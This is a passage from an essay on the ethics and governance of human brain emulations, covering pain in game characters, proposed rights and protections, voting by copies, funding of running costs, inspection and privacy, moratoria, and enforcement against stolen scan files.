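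It is harder to know whether a character without an original is only acting. A program that responded to pain perfectly, in every situation and for years, might need inner workings so much like ours that it would really feel pain, but game characters don't have to be that convincing. Ziesche and Yampolskiy point out that behaviour can be faked, so they prefer internal measurements, which should be easier to take in a computer than in an animal. Someone inspecting the guard could look for the kind of activity that Rainville found in the anterior cingulate, though it would still be difficult to interpret.

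### What cruelty does to the player

Even if the guard only acts as if he is in pain, some people would object to a game in which players torture him for fun. Immanuel Kant thought that we have no direct duties to animals, but that a man who shoots his faithful old dog because it is no longer useful damages his own humanity. Kant told his students that someone who is cruel to animals also becomes hard in his dealings with people. One could say the same of players who torture lifelike characters.

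Kant's claim is partly a prediction. Research on violent games gives it only weak support and suggests that any effect is probably small. In 2018, Anna Prescott and colleagues combined 24 studies with more than 17,000 participants and found that young people who played violent games became slightly more physically aggressive over time. In 2019, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein studied about 1,000 British teenagers and found no link between how much they played violent games and how aggressive their carers said they were.

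The players in these studies knew that nobody was suffering. Someone who shoots a soldier in an ordinary game is usually trying to win, like a chess player taking a pawn. A player who believed the soldier could feel pain and shot him in the knees to hear him scream would be acting cruelly, even if the soldier felt nothing. We can't learn from these studies how acting that way would affect the player.

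A careless player who assumes that the guard is only acting is less cruel than Daly, but if the guard feels the sword, it hurts just as much.

The most serious danger may come from games that mix characters who can feel with characters who can't. Players who have heard thousands of convincing screams from characters who feel nothing will learn, reasonably, to ignore them. If the studio then secretly adds one character who does feel pain, players will assume his begging is part of the game, however convincing it is.

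## Which rights and protections would be needed, and who would enforce them

A ban on amplified pain would help the palace guard, but not an accountant whose owner resets it every Friday or a companion that can't safely refuse a customer. Protecting emulations would take many rules, and some of them conflict.

In 2010 the futurist George Dvorsky suggested seven rights for conscious human emulations, and he later repeated them in Gizmodo. Under his proposal, nobody could shut an emulation down, experiment on it or change its code against its will. The emulation would also have the right to read its own code, decide whether to copy itself, keep its thoughts private and run its own life.

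Bostrom and Shulman's propositions cover far more issues, but they are tentative and mostly about AI. The post *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises them as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, like an adaptation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to minds it doesn't fit. A comment in the post's discussion, made on the authors' behalf, calls the list "the wreckage of an abandoned book project". A human-centred list suits human emulations better than other digital minds, because emulations start out wanting what humans want, but it works badly even for them wherever copying matters.

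The harms described so far call for ten protections.

| Protection | Harm it guards against | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| No inflicted or amplified pain | Torture, punishment, cruel games | Any sentient emulation |
| A way to stop or leave | Having no escape from an unbearable state or job | Any sentient emulation needs a way to stop, and a person also needs a way to leave |
| Tolerable speed and surroundings | Boredom and isolation | Any sentient emulation |
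| Protection from deletion | Losing its future | Any sentient emulation |
| Control over copying and editing | Theft, and changes that suit only the owner | Any sentient emulation, though only a person can decide for itself |
| Freedom from ownership | Sale, inheritance, seizure by creditors | A person |
| Truth about its condition | Deception | A person |
| Privacy of thought | Surveillance | A person |
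| Pay | Unpaid labour | A person who works |
| A voice | Having no way to complain or take part in politics | A person, while others need a representative |

"Person" here means an emulation that can understand its situation and make plans, as most human adults can. An emulated mouse is not a person in this sense and would have no use for a salary or a vote.

### What any emulation that can feel would need

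Pain should be the easiest harm to prevent. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg predicts that virtual painkillers could work much better than real ones, because a technician could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. A simulated body has no tissue to damage, so an emulation wouldn't need pain to warn it of injuries. The law could require owners to keep pain switched off unless the emulation asks for it, and never to set it higher than the original person would have felt. The machine would have to log every change to these settings so that an inspector could check them.

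An emulation that feels no pain can still be frightened or miserable. Bostrom and Shulman propose a broader standard, under which digital minds should spend the overwhelming majority of their subjective time in states that are good for them, and no time in states that are very bad. They also oppose creating minds that suffer for entertainment, though they would let a contented digital actor play a character in pain. The exception is an actor with a mind so powerful that it might imagine the character in enough detail for the character itself to suffer, even while the actor feels fine. An emulated human presumably could not do this, just as a living actor cannot.

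An emulation also needs a pause control that its owner can't disable. If it can't speak or move, software would have to pause it whenever its brain activity resembled severe distress, but nobody can yet read such activity reliably. Sandberg worries about perpetual hibernation, since a paused emulation can't ask anyone to restart it. Someone other than the owner should therefore review each pause on a set date.

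Even simple animals need suitable surroundings. European law requires laboratories to give mice nesting material, and an emulated mouse would need a simulated equivalent. A human emulation would need much more, including company.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest storing the final state of each digital mind when its run ends, so that it isn't permanently lost. Their proposal is for today's most advanced AI systems, and they think it might be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of the running budget on storage. For an emulation that costs $10,000 a year to run, as in the earlier wage example, that would be $10 a year.

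If storing every emulation's final state is too expensive, Bostrom and Shulman would keep enough information to reconstruct it exactly, such as the starting file and all the inputs. This is a poor substitute for storing the final state if the emulation has suffered. Someone would have to run its life again to recover that state, and by their own account a second run produces a second set of experiences, so the emulation would have to go through the suffering again before anyone could rescue it.

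Whoever stores an emulation also has to respect its wishes about storage. A thief can steal a stored file and restart it, and some people would rather have no copy left than take that risk.

### What a person would need as well

The accountant can't be free while someone else controls the machine it runs on. Sandberg (quoted by Chomanski) proposes that emulated people should have legal protection or ownership of their hardware, because it is in a sense their body. Creditors of a bankrupt hosting company then couldn't seize the accountant's server, just as they couldn't repossess a patient's pacemaker. The accountant would also need the independent adviser described earlier.

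Editing is harder to regulate, because an edit can make the emulation approve of the edit. Bostrom and Shulman propose letting an earlier saved state judge the result. Suppose the accountant saves itself on Monday and has its love of painting removed on Tuesday. A month later, someone restarts the Monday version and shows it how the edited one is living. If the Monday version is horrified, it can veto the change.

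This is a clever safeguard, but it gives one version power over another. The edited accountant may have made friends during the month and may not want to disappear. After ten years, a veto that erased it would be close to killing it. The review should therefore happen before the two versions become very different, and someone other than the owner should inform the Monday version.

The right to live at real-time speed is more controversial. Sandberg argues that human rights mostly depend on dealing with other people and institutions, so an emulated person needs to be able to interact with them in real time. He adds "I/O rights", meaning rights to send and receive messages. He thinks these must include contact with people outside the virtual world, because they control whether that world continues.

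Hanson quotes this argument in *Random Rights Are Bad* and objects that such rights take away options. If the law made every food truck provide waiters, tablecloths and free drinks, the trucks would close and diners would have only expensive restaurants left. Similarly, an emulation that costs $10,000 a year to run at normal speed might be content to live at a thousandth of that speed for $10. A law that required normal speed would make its life a thousand times more expensive, and perhaps nobody would start the emulation.

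Some commenters replied that emulations could waive the right, so it would restrict only owners who isolate them against their will. Hanson agrees that there are good reasons to stop people from forcing emulations into lives they didn't choose, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. But a waiver is hardly voluntary if the owner won't run any emulation that refuses to sign it, so at least the ban on torture should be impossible to waive.

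A cheaper rule would guarantee some real-time contact each day. An hour a day at normal speed would cost about $417 a year, which a slow emulation might be able to afford.

Emulations' rights to be paid and to be heard also depend on contact with outsiders, because an emulation can't report unpaid wages if its owner reads and blocks its messages. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if most work takes place inside computers, minimum wage and safety laws will have to apply there.

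*FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a work of fiction, imagines how emulations could protect themselves without any law. LoadBear, an emulation, announces that its copies will work only for owners who don't torture them, let them talk to outsiders, and don't impose an unreasonable debt on them for starting them. Each copy must also have a fair chance of paying off its debt or going free. The copies keep the agreement because the owner could delete them, and because a reputation for honesty makes it more likely that some copy will survive.

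This works rather like a trade union whose members are all copies of one person. An owner could break it by editing a copy, or by starting copies one after another until one gave in. Outside contact is the most important demand, because without it nobody can tell whether the owner honours the other terms.

### Who would speak for a partial emulation

A badly damaged emulation may be unable to complain, hire a lawyer or understand a contract. It would need a guardian, as some humans do.

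An emulation's owner shouldn't be its guardian, since a painful experiment or a profitable job may be good for the owner and terrible for the emulation. The person who was scanned, if still alive, knows what the emulation used to enjoy and fear, but may have sold the scan or be embarrassed by the damaged copy. A court could appoint an independent guardian, who would consult that person and the family. The guardian would need access to the emulation's settings and records, and the power to order pain relief, a pause or a repair.

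As a more modest start, Bostrom and Shulman propose that at least the largest AI organisations appoint someone to represent the interests of digital minds. This might be only part of that person's job at first, with more resources and independence over time. A representative employed by the company would be better than none, but would have little power to stop it from selling its main product.

The guardian would also have to judge what the emulation can feel. Sandberg's rule is to treat an emulation like its original unless there is good evidence not to, and he gave Ars Technica two examples of such evidence for animals. If the emulation's electrical activity looks nothing like the real animal's, the copy is probably poor. If the activity looks like an epileptic seizure, the emulation is probably not conscious, though he found this case more worrying. A guardian could use the same signs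 to judge a damaged human emulation, as long as its owner wasn't the only source of the readings.

It would be very hard to decide what to do with imperfect emulations. Koene (2025), in *From Structure to Self*, lists discarding them among the field's ethical problems. Builders may make many versions from one scan and keep only the best. A guardian for the rejected versions might prefer to store them until someone could repair them, while the builders would want to delete them to free disk space.

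To help emulations that can't speak for themselves, Chomanski also suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. This would give strangers a reason to look for abuse, but, as he admits, it would also make abuse profitable for them. He hopes that companies selling liability insurance to the makers would limit the problem. An insurer that had to pay the damages would want to check on its customers.

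### One person, one vote

Elections depend on nobody being able to produce a large number of adult voters overnight. Sandberg, quoted in Live Science, worries about "ballot box stuffing" with copies. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a being that can split and merge at will. On 1 November it splits into a million people, who all claim unemployment benefit. On 2 November they all vote for the same candidate, and the next day they merge back into one person with a million benefit payments.

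Human emulations couldn't merge so easily, but splitting would be enough to swing an election. If a candidate were losing by 4.8 million votes to 5.2 million, 400,001 votes from copies of a loyal supporter would change the result. If each copy costs $10,000 a year to run, running all of them for the hour it takes to vote would cost about $457,000.

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of emulated minds. One option is to give each original a single vote, which all the copies share. This removes the incentive to make copies to gain votes, but someone could weaken a woman's vote by copying her without her permission. Two copies that separated 30 years ago and disagree about everything would also get only half a vote each, even though identical twins get one each.

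A waiting period seems fairer. A new copy might get a full vote only after 18 years had passed in both clock time and subjective time. The rule needs clock time because a copy running a thousand times faster than a human would live through 18 years in less than a week. It also needs subjective time because otherwise someone could make the copies, pause them and wake them on an election day 18 years later. Under this rule, getting the 400,001 votes would cost about $72 billion and take 18 years.

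Having to wait for the vote is hard on copies, who have an adult's judgement from the start. They should have every other political right immediately, including free speech and access to the courts. If the scan kills the original, the first emulation should inherit that person's vote, because otherwise people would lose the vote by becoming emulations.

Bostrom and Shulman would also allow limits on the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to make the crime less rewarding. They stress that such limits needn't imply that the copies have a lower moral status.

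### Who pays for the computing

A right to keep running protects an emulation only if someone pays for the electricity. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a man who builds a robot with a human-like mind for $1,000 and pays $10 a month to maintain it. After two years, he decides to spend the money on a magazine subscription instead. They think creating such a being is about as serious and irrevocable as having a child, so he has to keep paying or find it another way to live.

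If the maker has to pay for running an emulation, the money may run out when the maker goes bankrupt. A safer rule would require the maker to deposit the money before starting the emulation. If the fund earns 3% a year above inflation, a deposit of about $333,000 would cover a running cost of $10,000 a year indefinitely. About $3,300 would be enough to run the emulation at a hundredth of normal speed, if the cost fell in proportion. An emulation that wanted to copy itself would have to provide the same deposit for its copy, as any other maker would.

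If taxpayers guaranteed every emulation an income of $10,000 a year, a million new copies would add $10 billion to the annual cost. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think that a universal safety net would soon require limits on copying. The government could pay to run illegal copies at a slow speed, since they already exist and did nothing wrong, while it tried to recover the money from whoever made them.

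Making people pay for their own running time would favour the rich. *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the newsletter of the Carboncopies Foundation, a charity that promotes brain emulation, summarises a warning from Linssen and Koene about "tiers" of emulation, in which money determines how well someone thinks, how fast they run or even how happy they are. A guaranteed minimum would mean that nobody had to accept a cheaper mind in order to exist, although these differences would remain.

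### Privacy and inspection

Dvorsky wants emulations to be able to hide their thoughts, and Sandberg wants strict privacy protection. But Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to monitor any hardware that can run digital minds, including private computers, because someone could secretly imprison or torture a mind there. They compare this monitoring to child protection services.

One proposal is for the inspector itself to be a digital mind. It would have full access to the computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then lose its memory of everything else. Anyone could read its code in advance to check that it did nothing more.

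This would protect privacy much better than a human inspector could, but only if the law fixed the questions. A government that could choose its own questions might ask whether the accountant supports the opposition. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one possibility in a million, so a series of short reports could reveal a great deal. The inspector might also be sentient, and somebody would then have to check whether it had agreed to lose its memory repeatedly.

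Inspectors could find many of the worst abuses without reading an emulation's thoughts, by checking the number of instances, their speed, their pain settings and the history of edits. They could start with these checks and look at brain activity only with permission from the emulation, its guardian or a court.

### Not making such minds

To prevent the problem from arising, Metzinger demanded in a 2021 paper a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it, to be gradually refined as people learn more. Part of such a ban might be fairly easy to enforce for human emulations, because slicing and imaging an entire human brain takes a large laboratory, which is much harder to hide than a program.

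Chomanski objects that a ban would give up any benefits of emulation and might push the work onto a black market run by unscrupulous people. A ban alone also would not protect emulations that already exist. If a country banned emulation but gave emulations no rights, police who raided an illegal laboratory might destroy the victims as contraband. A moratorium would therefore need to include most of the protections in the table.

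Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend two less sweeping policies for designers. One, the Excluded Middle Policy, is to create only beings whose moral status is clear, one way or the other. If experts disagree about whether a being is conscious, the side that wins the argument may be wrong. Society might then enslave and kill people without realising it, or sacrifice real human interests for machines that have no interests.

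Applied to emulations, this policy would be nearly as strict as Metzinger's, because experts still disagree about whether even a perfect emulation would feel anything, and partial emulations are even less clear. But it would stop applying to faithful emulations once there was a good enough theory of consciousness, not on a set date.

Under their Emotional Alignment Design Policy, Schwitzgebel and Garza want a being's appearance to evoke emotional reactions that match its real moral status. Their example of a mismatch is ASIMO, a cute humanoid robot made by Honda. If ASIMO and a stranger both fell off a ship, a passenger fooled by the robot's cries for help might save it and let the stranger drown.

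With emulated workers, people are more likely to make the opposite mistake and overlook feelings that exist. A client who sees only finished accounts has no reason to think about the feelings of the accountant who prepared them. The policy would have the firm show clients that somebody is doing the work, perhaps by letting them speak to the accountant. In a game, it would rule out mixing characters who have feelings with identical-looking characters who don't.

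However, an owner could easily give a miserable emulation a smiling face, so the emulation itself would have to control its face and voice. Some customers would also buy an emulation because they knew it could suffer.

### Licences, inspectors and locked files

Chomanski doubts that licensing the makers of emulations, inspecting their work and punishing abuse would protect anyone very well, though this is the obvious approach if people do make emulations. He explains his doubt with a story.

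A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but will also implant a device that lets a man called Balthasar change the child's personality, or kill the child, at the press of a button. Balthasar could accept if everyone always acted justly, but it would be wrong to accept if everyone were selfish and cruel. In the real world, whether he may accept depends on what would stop him from abusing his power.

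An official could watch Balthasar, but officials can also be selfish or ignorant. Chomanski fears that companies would capture a licensing board, because permission to make emulations would be worth a lot of money. He cites studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and notes there is little solid evidence that ethics boards protect research subjects. The main American law on laboratory animals excludes most of the rats and mice used in research, so a similar law might leave out emulated mice too.

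His evidence shows that inspection often works badly, but not that emulations would be better off without it. Investigators mostly visit families that are already in trouble, so studies of those families can't easily show how many other parents behave better because investigators exist. A parent can also hide what happened last week from a home visitor, whereas a tamper-proof log would let inspectors see how an emulation had been treated.

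Another approach is to deny the owner sole control of the scan file. Cryptographers can split a digital key into three parts so that any two will open a file but one alone will not. If the accountant, an independent trustee and the firm each held a part, the firm couldn't start an instance by itself. The accountant and the trustee could also take the file to another firm without the first firm's permission.

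The arrangement is weakest while an instance is running. An ordinary computer has to hold the emulation in readable form, along with the accountant's part of the key, so whoever controls the computer could copy both. Sandberg suggests tamper-resistant hardware, or simulations that stay encrypted while they run. Either would help, though security engineers have often broken supposedly tamper-proof devices.

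Theft of a scan file would be very hard to undo. Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. Unlike kidnapping a human, though, copying a scan file leaves the original in place, so its custodian may never notice.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) think it would be safer to develop brain emulation openly if people can keep the computers that run emulations secure. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous. They tentatively favour open methods and free software. That needn't mean publishing anybody's scan, just as a hospital can use a published surgical technique and still keep its patients' records private.

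### Letting emulations choose their protectors

Chomanski prefers to have companies compete to protect emulations. He assumes that human emulations could earn money and would spend some of it on protection. Each company would look for badly treated emulations because they would be potential customers, and an emulation that disliked its protector could switch to another.

Governments could compete in the same way. If emulations could choose their citizenship, countries would offer them good conditions in return for taxes. Chomanski thinks this is more promising than one central authority because it doesn't depend on anybody's goodwill. Emulations neglected by a single authority would have nowhere else to go.

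He also considers the republican answer, letting citizens challenge the authority's decisions. He worries that most voters know little about even basic policy and might not care enough about emulations to find out how well the government protects them. That is plausible, although voters have sometimes supported costly protections for strangers, including laws against slavery.

Competition requires that customers can leave, but an owner who controls an emulation's messages can stop it from contacting a protection company. The emulations in most danger would therefore be the hardest to reach. Chomanski would reply that companies have a financial reason to search for them, but a company still needs authority to enter the owner's premises and take the file. If the owner refuses, somebody has to decide who is right and enforce the decision.

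Paying for protection is another problem. If Hanson is right about wages, a free emulation might have only a few hundred dollars a year left after covering its running costs. It could buy cheap protection, perhaps by pooling money with thousands of its copies, but it couldn't outbid a rich owner. A protection company that held the emulation's file would have much the same power over it as an owner.

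Countries might compete to attract the makers of emulations rather than the emulations. Chomanski mentions this "race to the bottom" and says he isn't sure how to solve it. Shipping is a discouraging precedent, because shipowners rather than sailors choose where ships are registered, and many choose countries such as Panama and Liberia partly to avoid stricter rules and higher labour costs at home.

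Competition also does little to protect emulations that can't sign a contract, as Chomanski accepts. They would have to rely on guardians and on lawsuits by other people.

The two approaches work better together. A central authority, backed by treaties, would guarantee emulations a few protections everywhere, such as outside contact, a ban on torture, and the right to leave with their files. Emulations who could leave might then do well by choosing among protectors and countries, a choice their owners would otherwise make for them.

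### Where the Carboncopies framework stands

Until there are laws, researchers could at least set rules for themselves. The Carboncopies Foundation has been working on an *Ethics Framework for Whole Brain Emulation*, partly because it saw people consider the ethics of AI only after the technology was in use. According to its December 2025 newsletter, the framework covers researchers' responsibilities over time, fair access and informed consent for patients, possible outcomes of the technology, and its effects on society.

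The newsletter described the framework as still in development, and no finished version seems to have appeared by late 2026. The Carboncopies Foundation's ethics page has a form for submitting concerns and still advertises a panel discussion from June 2024.

The planned topics mostly concern medicine, where the emulation is a patient and everyone involved is supposed to want what is best for it. That is a sensible starting point for a research charity. But a company that rents out a thousand copies of an accountant would have quite different interests, and it could choose not to follow a voluntary framework.

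### Private copies on private machines

Protections would be hardest to enforce against a person who has a stolen scan file and a computer at home. A licensed company has staff and customers who might report abuse. A kidnapper has to feed his victim, and her family will probably look for her. Someone who runs a stolen copy of the nurse needs no help, nobody is missing, and the copy can't shout to the neighbours. Its owner could torment it for years, or run a hundred copies at once.

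Chomanski argues that secret laboratories would be hard to keep secret because they would need a lot of money and staff, and that protection companies might detect them by their energy use. This is convincing as long as an hour of emulation costs $20,000 or more, but less so as computing gets cheaper. Someone with a stolen file can also skip the expensive brain scan, and could use less power by running the copy slowly.

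Bostrom and Shulman would let society monitor private machines. If ordinary computers could one day run a human mind, that would mean monitoring almost everyone, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Monitoring might also fail, because cryptographers already have ways of computing on data that stays encrypted throughout. These methods are far too slow to run a brain at present, but with faster versions, an inspector could search a computer and find only what looked like random numbers. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

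Chip makers could build processors that run emulations only with an official key. Few companies make advanced chips, so governments might be able to enforce this. But whoever issued the keys could also switch off every free emulation in the world. Unless several independent bodies had to agree to its use, that power would be a worse danger than the one the keys were meant to prevent.

Images of child abuse, like emulated minds, are easy to copy and hide. Police and prosecutors follow payments, infiltrate the groups that trade the files, and prosecute people for possessing them. The same methods would catch some people who trade in stolen minds, though probably not someone who takes one file and never tells anybody.

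Nobody can promise to find every copy of a brain scan, and people deciding whether to be scanned should know that. Custody of the scan file therefore matters more than any later inspection. Few places could scan a human brain, and the law could require each of them to account for every copy it makes. But if a file leaks, it could be used for as long as it exists.
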